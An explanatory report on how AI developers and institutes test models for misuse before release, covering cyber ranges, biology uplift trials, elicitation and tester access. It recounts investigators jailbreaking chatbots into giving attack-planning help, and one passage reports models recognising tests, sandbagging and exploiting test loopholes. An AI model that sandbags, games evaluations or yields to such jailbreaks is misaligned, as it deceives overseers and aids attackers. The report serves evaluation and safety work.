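# How newly discovered AI misuse is fed back into safety tests before a model's release

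## What pre-release misuse tests are and why they need updating

A pre-release misuse test checks whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. The developer or an outside body runs it before the public can use the model. Of these harms, companies' safety policies most often name biological weapons and cyber attacks. Developers began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that also tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release.

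Pre-release misuse tests cover only the misuse that the people writing them thought of. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) give the deliberately odd example of a model with a synthetic voice that breaks into air-traffic radio and causes crashes. Nobody will test for that unless somebody thinks to ask whether a model could do it. After release, many more people try out the model, some for criminal purposes, and the testers can learn what they missed. The rest of this report is about feeding those discoveries back into the tests for the next model.

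### A small example

People in computer security have long trained with a game called capture the flag. The organiser sets up a server with a known weakness and hides a string of characters, called the flag, on it. Suppose the server runs a web shop whose login box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A player who notices this can type a database command instead of a username, get in, and read the flag.

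To turn the game into a test of an AI model, the tester gives the model a command line and a connection to the server and tells it to find the flag. This is a capability test, which measures what a model can do towards a harmful goal. Marking it takes no judgement, because a program compares the model's answer with the hidden string. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), praises this convenience but criticises the format for being all-or-nothing, because a model that gets most of the way into the server scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress.

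Testers use many tasks of graded difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the tests UK AISI runs on each new model include 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The institute has been building harder tests since 2023 to keep pace with the models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and it also runs multi-step simulated attacks.

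Making a test suite harder does not make it cover more kinds of misuse, though. A suite of break-in puzzles doesn't measure how well a model sorts stolen files or drafts a ransom demand. If criminals turn out to want models mostly for those tasks, the suite will miss that misuse, however hard the puzzles are.

Much harmful work also has no flag to find. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for testing misuse. Automated tests, like the one above, are easy to repeat and cover many cases, but they poorly imitate how a real person would go back and forth with a model while working on a plan. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model by hand. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, to measure how much better or faster a person does a harmful task with the model than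 with other available tools. This difference is called uplift.

### Capability, safeguards and actual use

It takes separate evidence to establish what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether anyone is using it for harm.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition of capability from philosophy: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that declines to attack a web shop may still be able to do it. Capability testers therefore usually remove the refusals. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, run at its highest settings with the best supporting software available.

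Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a tester can never be sure of having finished. Goldstein and Sastry cite a finding that models did better when the prompt began by telling them to take a deep breath, an instruction testers would be unlikely to think of. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

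A safeguard test checks whether the model's protections stop harmful use, so the tester leaves them switched on. Some safeguard tests are general, such as trying to jailbreak a model (using hostile prompts to trick it into doing what it would otherwise refuse). Others are specific to one field, such as checking whether the protections stop a model from helping someone create a new pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* makes this distinction. The Forum is a non-profit that large AI developers fund and use to exchange safety information.

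There is decent evidence that a model's capability doesn't predict the strength of its safeguards. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put twelve commercial models through the same chemical and biological tests, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted an automated attacker over several turns of conversation, and how usable its answers were once it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they did comply. The AI judge scored about 20 points higher than human experts on a 100-point scale, so the paper uses the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. The ranking is enough to show that a developer reporting only refusals or only knowledge gives an incomplete account of a model's safety.

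An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, lacks most of the protections that a company puts around a model it hosts. There are therefore fewer safeguards to test, and what the model can do matters far more.

Whether anyone uses a model for harm depends on people, so no test can settle it. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the investigators' requests triggered safeguards on all four, but that the investigators bypassed them with common techniques and obtained usable information for planning an attack from each platform in under 12 hours.

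The GAO exercise is good evidence that people could beat the safeguards, but weaker evidence about capability. Anthropic fairly objected that GAO made no comparison without a model and so could not measure uplift, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports. GAO acknowledged in its summary that the information was not new and said the gain was in speed, with work taking hours instead of weeks or months. Yet GAO also said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO agreed, too, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes. The exercise provides no evidence about actual misuse, because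 the only attackers in it were auditors.

### Who sees what

Developers have the most direct access to evidence of misuse. When people use a model over the internet, the company that hosts it can keep their requests and the model's replies, and its staff can search these records for signs of crime. But each company can search only its own records. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that in the cases OpenAI made public in October 2025, hackers and propagandists typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. OpenAI's records therefore covered the planning but little of what followed. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer has no records to search, and investigators rely instead on criminal forums, leaked chat logs and interviews.

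Governments hold threat intelligence, organised knowledge of who is attacking or misusing systems and how, and they keep much of it secret. They also control some scientific knowledge, and Goldstein and Sastry point to nuclear science as a field where it may be hard to write a test that many different bodies could run. How much of this knowledge reaches the tests depends on institutions, some of which are weaker than others. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The small Commerce Department centre that assesses models, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth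 of its British counterpart's funding. The British institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that both companies would keep new models from it.

Specialist organisations hold private tests. xAI, for instance, built an internal set of biology and chemistry questions with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, runs private evaluations for developers and public ones at its own expense. It also hosts contests in which a community of more than 23,000 people attacks models' safeguards, and it builds new tests from the techniques they find. This feeds newly discovered attacks back into testing, though the description comes from the company's own press release, and the contestants are volunteers looking for flaws, who may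 behave quite differently from criminals. Keeping a test private stops models from learning the answers in training, but it also stops outsiders from checking the test's quality.

Independent researchers, journalists and ordinary users also find flaws, without any special access. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users who hinted at plans for violence. Eight of the ten gave help in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Outsiders can show that a protection fails, but they usually can't tell how many other people have already found the same flaw, which only the developer might be able to learn from its records.

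### An early statement of the idea

In 2024, Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, described how observed misuse should change what people test. They assess each misuse in three stages. The first, plausibility, is whether a model can do the harmful thing even once. The second, performance, is how well, reliably and cheaply the model does it, and whether it beats the tools an attacker already has. The third, observed use, is whether people do it in practice, and if so which people, how often and in what form.

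Their example of why the last stage matters is a terrorist group that wants to use a chemical weapon. Testers might focus on whether a model can design a new compound, while the group might use the model for logistics, choosing a time and place and working out how its members should communicate. A chemistry test would miss that use. Security analysts have made the same kind of mistake before. According to Goldstein and Sastry, American officials in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but criminals used encryption to hide instead.

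So findings from observed use should feed back into the earlier stages. A newly discovered misuse gives red-teamers something to look for and test-builders something to measure. The paper acknowledges that its sequence is simplified, since in practice the stages overlap and a discovery after release can prompt an unplanned round of red-teaming.

Goldstein and Sastry argue for how testing ought to work, but they offer no evidence that any developer had made it work. They also mostly set aside safeguards and say little about AI agents that act with little human direction. A more serious problem, which they raise themselves, is that much misuse goes undetected. If the undetected cases differ from the detected ones, tests built from known cases will lean towards misuse that is easy to catch.

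### The procedure in six steps

Together, these parties' work forms a cycle. No single organisation runs all of it, and developers differ in how much of it they do.

1. Build the tests. Experts write a threat scenario, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. They then devise tasks that stand in for those steps.
2. Run the tests, with outsiders as well as staff. An outside tester is an institute, company, non-profit or academic group that tests a model it did not build. Outside testers often get limited access, little information and not much time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, complain.
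3. Release the model. The developer compares the results with its thresholds, decides which safeguards the model needs, and either releases it or holds it back.
4. Detect misuse. Developers search their usage records, and other people report what they find.
5. Turn cases into tests. A misuse case is a documented instance, or a closely related group of instances, of someone using a model to cause or prepare harm. Somebody has to work out what the existing tests missed about it and write a task that would have caught it.
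6. Retest the next model. The enlarged suite goes back to step two.

OpenAI's response to GAO's investigation is a small example of the last two steps, although the requests came from investigators rather than criminals. The company reran the requests behind 325 of the responses it had reviewed on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. FedScoop adds that Astra refused the prompts behind the three responses that OpenAI considered to have broken its policies. GAO did not independently verify OpenAI's check.

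The check was also easy to pass, because a replay sends the same words again, whereas a person who is refused tries something else, as GAO's investigators did. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic made a similar criticism of current testing in a November 2026 paper, saying that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

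### Testing a released model again

Developers can also retest a model after its release. Even if the model has not changed, people find new jailbreaks, write better supporting software and connect it to new tools, so launch results become outdated. For this reason, Microsoft's policy calls for a first-stage check at least every six months, according to METR's comparison. Google DeepMind's policy ties new assessments to meaningful gains in ability, and the assessments continue until the company retires the model or releases a more capable one.

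A major advantage of retesting a released model is that the tester may already know some of what the test should find. If the developer knows from its records that the model gave a criminal real help, but the model scores zero on a new test for that kind of help, the test is probably bad. However, the developer has fewer ways to act on the result after release. It can strengthen the safeguards or close accounts, but it cannot undo the harm, and it cannot withdraw the model if the weights are public.

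A developer can still delay the release of a successor model, but nobody yet has a record of how people will use it. Testers therefore often rely on comparisons with earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative assessments, which compare a new model's scores with those of models already evaluated and infer the new model's risk from the difference. This works only if the older model was judged correctly. If people were misusing that model in a way the tests never covered, a finding that the new model is no more dangerous repeats the mistake. Running a new test for that misuse on both models avoids this, because the older model's score can then be linked to a known case of misuse.

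## Building a capability test from a threat scenario

Testers build harmless tasks that require the same skills as a threat scenario, because they can't directly test whether a model would help someone release a virus or shut down a hospital's computers. Each choice they make in turning the scenario into tasks affects what the final score means.

### From a harm to a task

Test design starts with a harm, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to begin with the most severe outcomes. They can find these by studying past disasters, such as the NotPetya malware, and by consulting specialists. For example, the harm might be the theft of a company's secret research files.

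The next step is to specify the actor, because a lone hacker and an intelligence agency could both steal the files but would need very different help from a model. Some developers describe the actor in more detail than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies of twelve developers and finds that Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular actor for either cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. The AI company Magic describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing.

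The same work proposes that testers specify six attributes of the actor before running any tests: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. These attributes determine details such as how many attempts the model should get. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an attacker who can make five attempts has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who can make a hundred is almost certain to.

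Developers' cyber policies mostly concern low-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the policies rarely set thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although such groups may be able to do the most damage. A test built around low-skilled attackers could easily miss a model that saves an expert team several weeks of work.

After defining the actor, the tester lists the steps of the attack. A standard list for cyber attacks is the Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's aim. Our file thief would have to find a way into the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, reach the research database and copy the files out.

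The tester then looks for the bottleneck, the stage that costs the attacker much time, skill or money. If the thief can easily buy a stolen password but would need weeks to find a route to the database, a model that writes better phishing emails adds little, while a model that finds the route adds a lot. (Google DeepMind has built a framework around this kind of reasoning, which comes up again when the report turns to misuse cases.)

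The tester then writes a task whose form depends on the scenario. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses capture-the-flag puzzles for scenarios where a model assists a human attacker and complete attacks for scenarios where it works alone. The puzzles fit their scenario less well than the complete attacks do, because they are an easier substitute for measuring a person and a model together. A model that fails a puzzle on its own may still help a person who can supply the missing step, and a model that solves it may be little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

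### Baselines, scores and triggers

A score means little without a baseline. Testers can time human experts on the same task, which shows how hard it is, but to measure uplift they have to compare the score with how well the scenario's actor would do without the model.

Good baselines take a lot of resources to produce. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AISI says it timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, the ones it most needs for judging the strongest models.

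The next step is scoring, where partial credit for a long attack is more informative than a pass or fail. Written answers are harder to score because experts are slow and AI judges are imperfect. The AI judge that Jin and colleagues used ranked models in roughly the same order as three human experts did. The match was closer for how well a model resisted an attacker (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for how usable its harmful answers were (0.63), which is what a biological test needs to measure.

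Finally, the tester decides in advance which result will trigger action. A developer that decides this after seeing the scores will be tempted to explain away the bad ones. For the file-theft scenario, the rule might be that the developer must add safeguards before release if even one of ten runs ends in a complete theft.

Company policies are often too vague to supply such a rule. Many refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what these terms mean. The Forum also recommends weighing several tests together, since any single test can give a misleading result. That is reasonable, but it also makes a worrying result easier to explain away. A developer could limit this by specifying a result on each test that would require a fuller investigation.

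Failures need a rule too, because a string of them is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model has a true chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

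If all thirty attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that limit to 1%, the tester would need about 300 attempts without a success.

Even then, the limit holds only for the test as the tester ran it. It doesn't cover an attacker with better tools or a different task that needs the same skill.

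### Five kinds of test

Testers choose among five main kinds of test, and the more realistic ones generally cost more.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and short problem-solving | Experts' time to write it; very little to run | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
| Task for an autonomous agent | One skill, such as breaking into a server, without human help | A secure computing environment and a supply of graded tasks | Whether the model can link many skills together, or help a person |
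| Simulated network | A long attack with many linked steps | Months to build; tens or hundreds of dollars per run | Human defenders, real users and the mess of real networks |
| Expert red-teaming | What a skilled person can get out of the model | Specialists' time, again for each new model | How a novice would fare; results vary with the experts |
| Controlled trial | How much the model improves people's performance | Many participants, weeks of work and sometimes a laboratory | Models that come out after the trial; small effects, unless the trial is very large |

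The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a well-known set of 322 questions written by virologists with doctoral-level training. The questions describe situations in a virology laboratory and ask for the practical know-how to deal with them, such as finding out why an experiment failed. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives the results of an AI model called Beam, the VCT therefore measures knowledge relevant to biological risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

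Human experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that need no images. A model can therefore outscore the experts while getting most of the questions wrong. Scores also depend on which questions a developer used. The Beam report gives the full test as 279 questions instead of 322 and leaves out the 172 that require images, so its score isn't directly comparable with a score on the whole test.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are the standard agent task in cyber security, but each one tests only one small skill. The UK institute began by adapting public puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that these were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders use. The institute later built its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

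### UK AISI's simulated networks

The institute's range called The Last Ones resembles the file-theft scenario. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones for scoring, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

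The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 but never finished. According to AISI, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

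The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it began building harder ranges.

The institute spent five months on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The company has separate networks for its offices, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. The model has to recover a scrambled form (the hash) of the research network's administrator password. The builders deliberately left no route to this goal, unlike in The Last Ones, where they had laid one out. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2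 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

In results that the institute published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The rule of three also applies to successes, so 12 out of 12 is still consistent with a true failure rate of somewhat over 20%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

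A mistake in the router's set-up gave the models an easier start than the institute intended, letting them reach internal servers from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it is partly inside a network than of how it would get in. The network also had no human security team, cloud services or real users. The testers had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

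These limits are serious. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results are strong evidence that these models can find their own way through a well-configured but unmonitored network, but almost no evidence about whether they could do so unnoticed.

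Zero Energy also comes close to OpenAI's existing "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks, which includes devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In Zero Energy, the models received only the objective and developed new techniques to reach it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* notes that OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical.

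### Experts and novices

A simulated network tests a model working alone. To learn how much a model helps people, testers need people.

In expert red-teaming, specialists can follow up a half-useful answer and judge whether a plan would work, which an automatic marker can't do well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that Anthropic's experts came to see Claude Opus 4.6 as speeding up research without producing truly new insights. Multiple-choice questions could hardly have shown this. But the findings depend on who the experts are and what resources they have. Anthropic still couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

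Controlled trials measure uplift directly. Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities published one in March 2026. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. However, the tasks were done on a computer, so the trial did not test the hands-on work that making a virus also requires.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory side in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked without instructors on five tasks that together represented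 building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy. The developers' safety classifiers, which would normally block some biological questions, were off.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered publicly in advance, was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five without (6.6%). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

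The models may still have helped. With nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

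Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They built this model after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

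Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that do well on question sets helped participants so little. First, experts write the questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and the wrong materials. Second, the participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But using a model more was not associated with greater success in cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

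The trial left out two hard parts of a real attempt, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did the steps as separate tasks. However, the models date from mid-2025 and are now well out of date, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a more worrying account. It reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Both findings can be true, because models could make some individual procedures possible for novices, as the cell culture result suggests, without enabling many of them to complete a whole sequence.

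### Elicitation

The result of a capability test depends partly on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities. Elicitation includes choosing the prompts and tools, deciding how much computing power the model may use, and sometimes training it further. If testers do this poorly, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold and release it with weak safeguards, and attackers may later discover what it can do.

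Models did better in the UK institute's tests when they were allowed more computing. Computing use roughly tracks the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The institute allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its narrow cyber tasks. It reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within that limit, and solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the limit. On the simulated networks, models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

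The institute keeps the low limit on purpose, because without it the newest models would solve nearly everything and the institute could no longer compare them with earlier ones. The limit makes sense for measuring a trend, but it is a bad way to measure the most a model can do. A tester who needs both measurements should run the test twice, once with the fixed limit and once with the best effort available.

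Testers can't spend unlimited effort on elicitation, so the scenario has to define how much is enough. OpenAI's policy is to match the high end of what it expects attackers to manage. Under Microsoft's, testers should extrapolate to the resources that attackers have. This is another reason to describe the actor precisely. A hundred attempts with custom software would overstate the danger from someone with a laptop and a few hours, but might be a fair test for a criminal group.

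Developers also use different methods to elicit a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this makes their results hard to compare, even when they use the same puzzles. A higher score at one company might reflect a more capable model or better supporting software.

### Scenarios without observed cases

Cyber testers can check their scenarios against real attacks. Security companies publish reports on how criminals broke in, and catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK record their methods. Evidence of attackers using AI is also growing. Biological testers have little or nothing comparable, since there are few or no known cases of people using AI models to build biological weapons. They can't responsibly wait for cases either, because a single successful attack could kill very many people.

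Biological tests therefore have to rely on forecasts. Experts work out which steps an attacker would need to take and guess which would be hardest for a novice. Test-builders then write tasks for those steps. If the experts guess wrong, a model can score highly on a step that was not an obstacle to attackers.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that this can happen. Experts had assumed that novices would find it hard to grow cells, because the work depends on skills people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected. In a separate forecasting study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the one for the AI group was too high by a factor of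 five.

Developers have nevertheless acted on these forecasts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial does not show that this caution was mistaken, because its confidence interval includes a large effect and the companies were also preparing for a rare event that would cause enormous harm.

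Such trials can still help testers correct the scenario. If novices mostly fail at assembling DNA, testers should focus more on measuring whether newer models can help with it. Trials can provide some of the evidence about bottlenecks that cyber testers get from real attacks, although the volunteers are not terrorists and the tasks are deliberately harmless.

### Why test scores predict real use poorly

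Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would for a customer, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, and check whether it does worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. None of these methods is conclusive. The problem mainly makes failed tests harder to interpret, because a model that breaks into a hardened network has the ability to do so whether or not it recognised the exercise.

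The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that models exploit loopholes in tests, which can let them score well without doing what the test is supposed to measure. Testers deal with this by reading the records of each run and fixing the test. The router mistake in Zero Energy is a similar problem. It gave the models an unintended way in, and the institute missed it when checking the design. According to Mathur, the next version will isolate the network better and have two starting points, one outside it and one inside.

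Models' abilities are also "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it, meaning that a model can do some very difficult things while failing at seemingly easy ones. A high score on one task may therefore be a poor guide to the next step of the same attack, and a failure can be equally misleading. The AI Security Institute built a second range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment. A later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. Scoring each stage separately lets testers see where a model stopped, and starting some runs from a later stage would show what it could do beyond that point.

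Some of these problems, along with weak elicitation, make a model look safer than it is. Others make it look more dangerous, because simulated networks lack defenders and question sets don't test whether the user could act on the answers. Testers can't correct for both by adding a safety margin, but they can state which way each test is likely to err for the actor in the scenario and check it with a different kind of test. In biology, they could run a question set on every new model and an occasional laboratory trial to learn how far high scores translate into help for a novice. A later section covers further errors caused by old and leaked tests.

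## How outside testers get access before release

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the developer largely sets the terms. Those terms limit what testers can conclude, particularly when they find nothing alarming.

### From agreement to published result

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and a government institute wants to test whether it could carry out the file theft from the previous section. They first need a contract. Charnock and colleagues list a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter and agreed rules for the test among the documents that can protect the developer's secrets. If the institute has a standing agreement with the developer, it can skip much of the negotiation.

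The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may be a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. For a capability test, the institute wants a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants the developer to switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies. If the version meant for customers failed to steal the files, that might only show that the safeguards worked.

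The model may also change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that even over 20 business days, it can become too different from the version the testers used. The developer could rerun some of the institute's tasks on the final version, but the institute might not want to share its private tasks.

Testers often get very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. With three weeks or less, testers can use basic prompts and existing tests, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. Tests on hard simulated networks are especially difficult to fit in, since a single run on one of them, Zero Energy, can last more than a day. UK AISI can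 run many copies at once, but if the first batch reveals a fault in the network, a week leaves little time to fix it and start again.

During the test, the institute reads the model's answers. It may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can help show whether the model got stuck or refused. Developers sometimes share their own test results, though perhaps only in outline. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is reassuring only if OpenAI's tests were good, and METR would have needed the full reports to judge that.

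The developer reads the findings, and when the tester is a government body, other officials may read them too. The public may see only a short account in the developer's system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. This account can include awkward findings, such as Apollo's concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might reflect memorised tests or the model's awareness that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's own system card for this concern. But if a tester thinks the developer's account is too favourable, a secrecy agreement may prevent the tester from publishing the evidence.

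Finally, the developer may not have to act on the findings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the product improvements that the agreements support as voluntary. If our institute found that the model could steal the files, it could warn the developer and perhaps other parts of government, but under such an agreement it would have to rely on the developer to add safeguards or delay the release.

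### What each level of access can show

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each covering what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. At the lowest level, black-box access, testers can send requests and read replies but can't look inside the model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside and lets testers train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, testers can see and change the model's internal calculations.

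| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Conclusions it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests and replies, including from versions without refusals; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, a summary of internal results, details of safeguards | The model has a particular ability or an obvious weakness; only basic assurance that it lacks others |
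| 2 | Also further training, the probabilities of possible next words, and the classifiers' verdicts | Also the methods behind internal tests and non-public settings | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards hold |
| 3 | Also full access to internal calculations and to the classifiers | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate estimate, including checks for hidden abilities and of the developer's own claims |

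Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, and the second for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. The third might suit cases where the release decision depends on the result.

More access matters most when a model doesn't show a dangerous ability in a test, because better elicitation might still have brought the ability out. Extra access therefore mainly makes a reassuring result more believable, which gives a developer with a safe model a reason to grant that access. Testers with more time and information can also recheck an alarming result to avoid exaggerating the danger.

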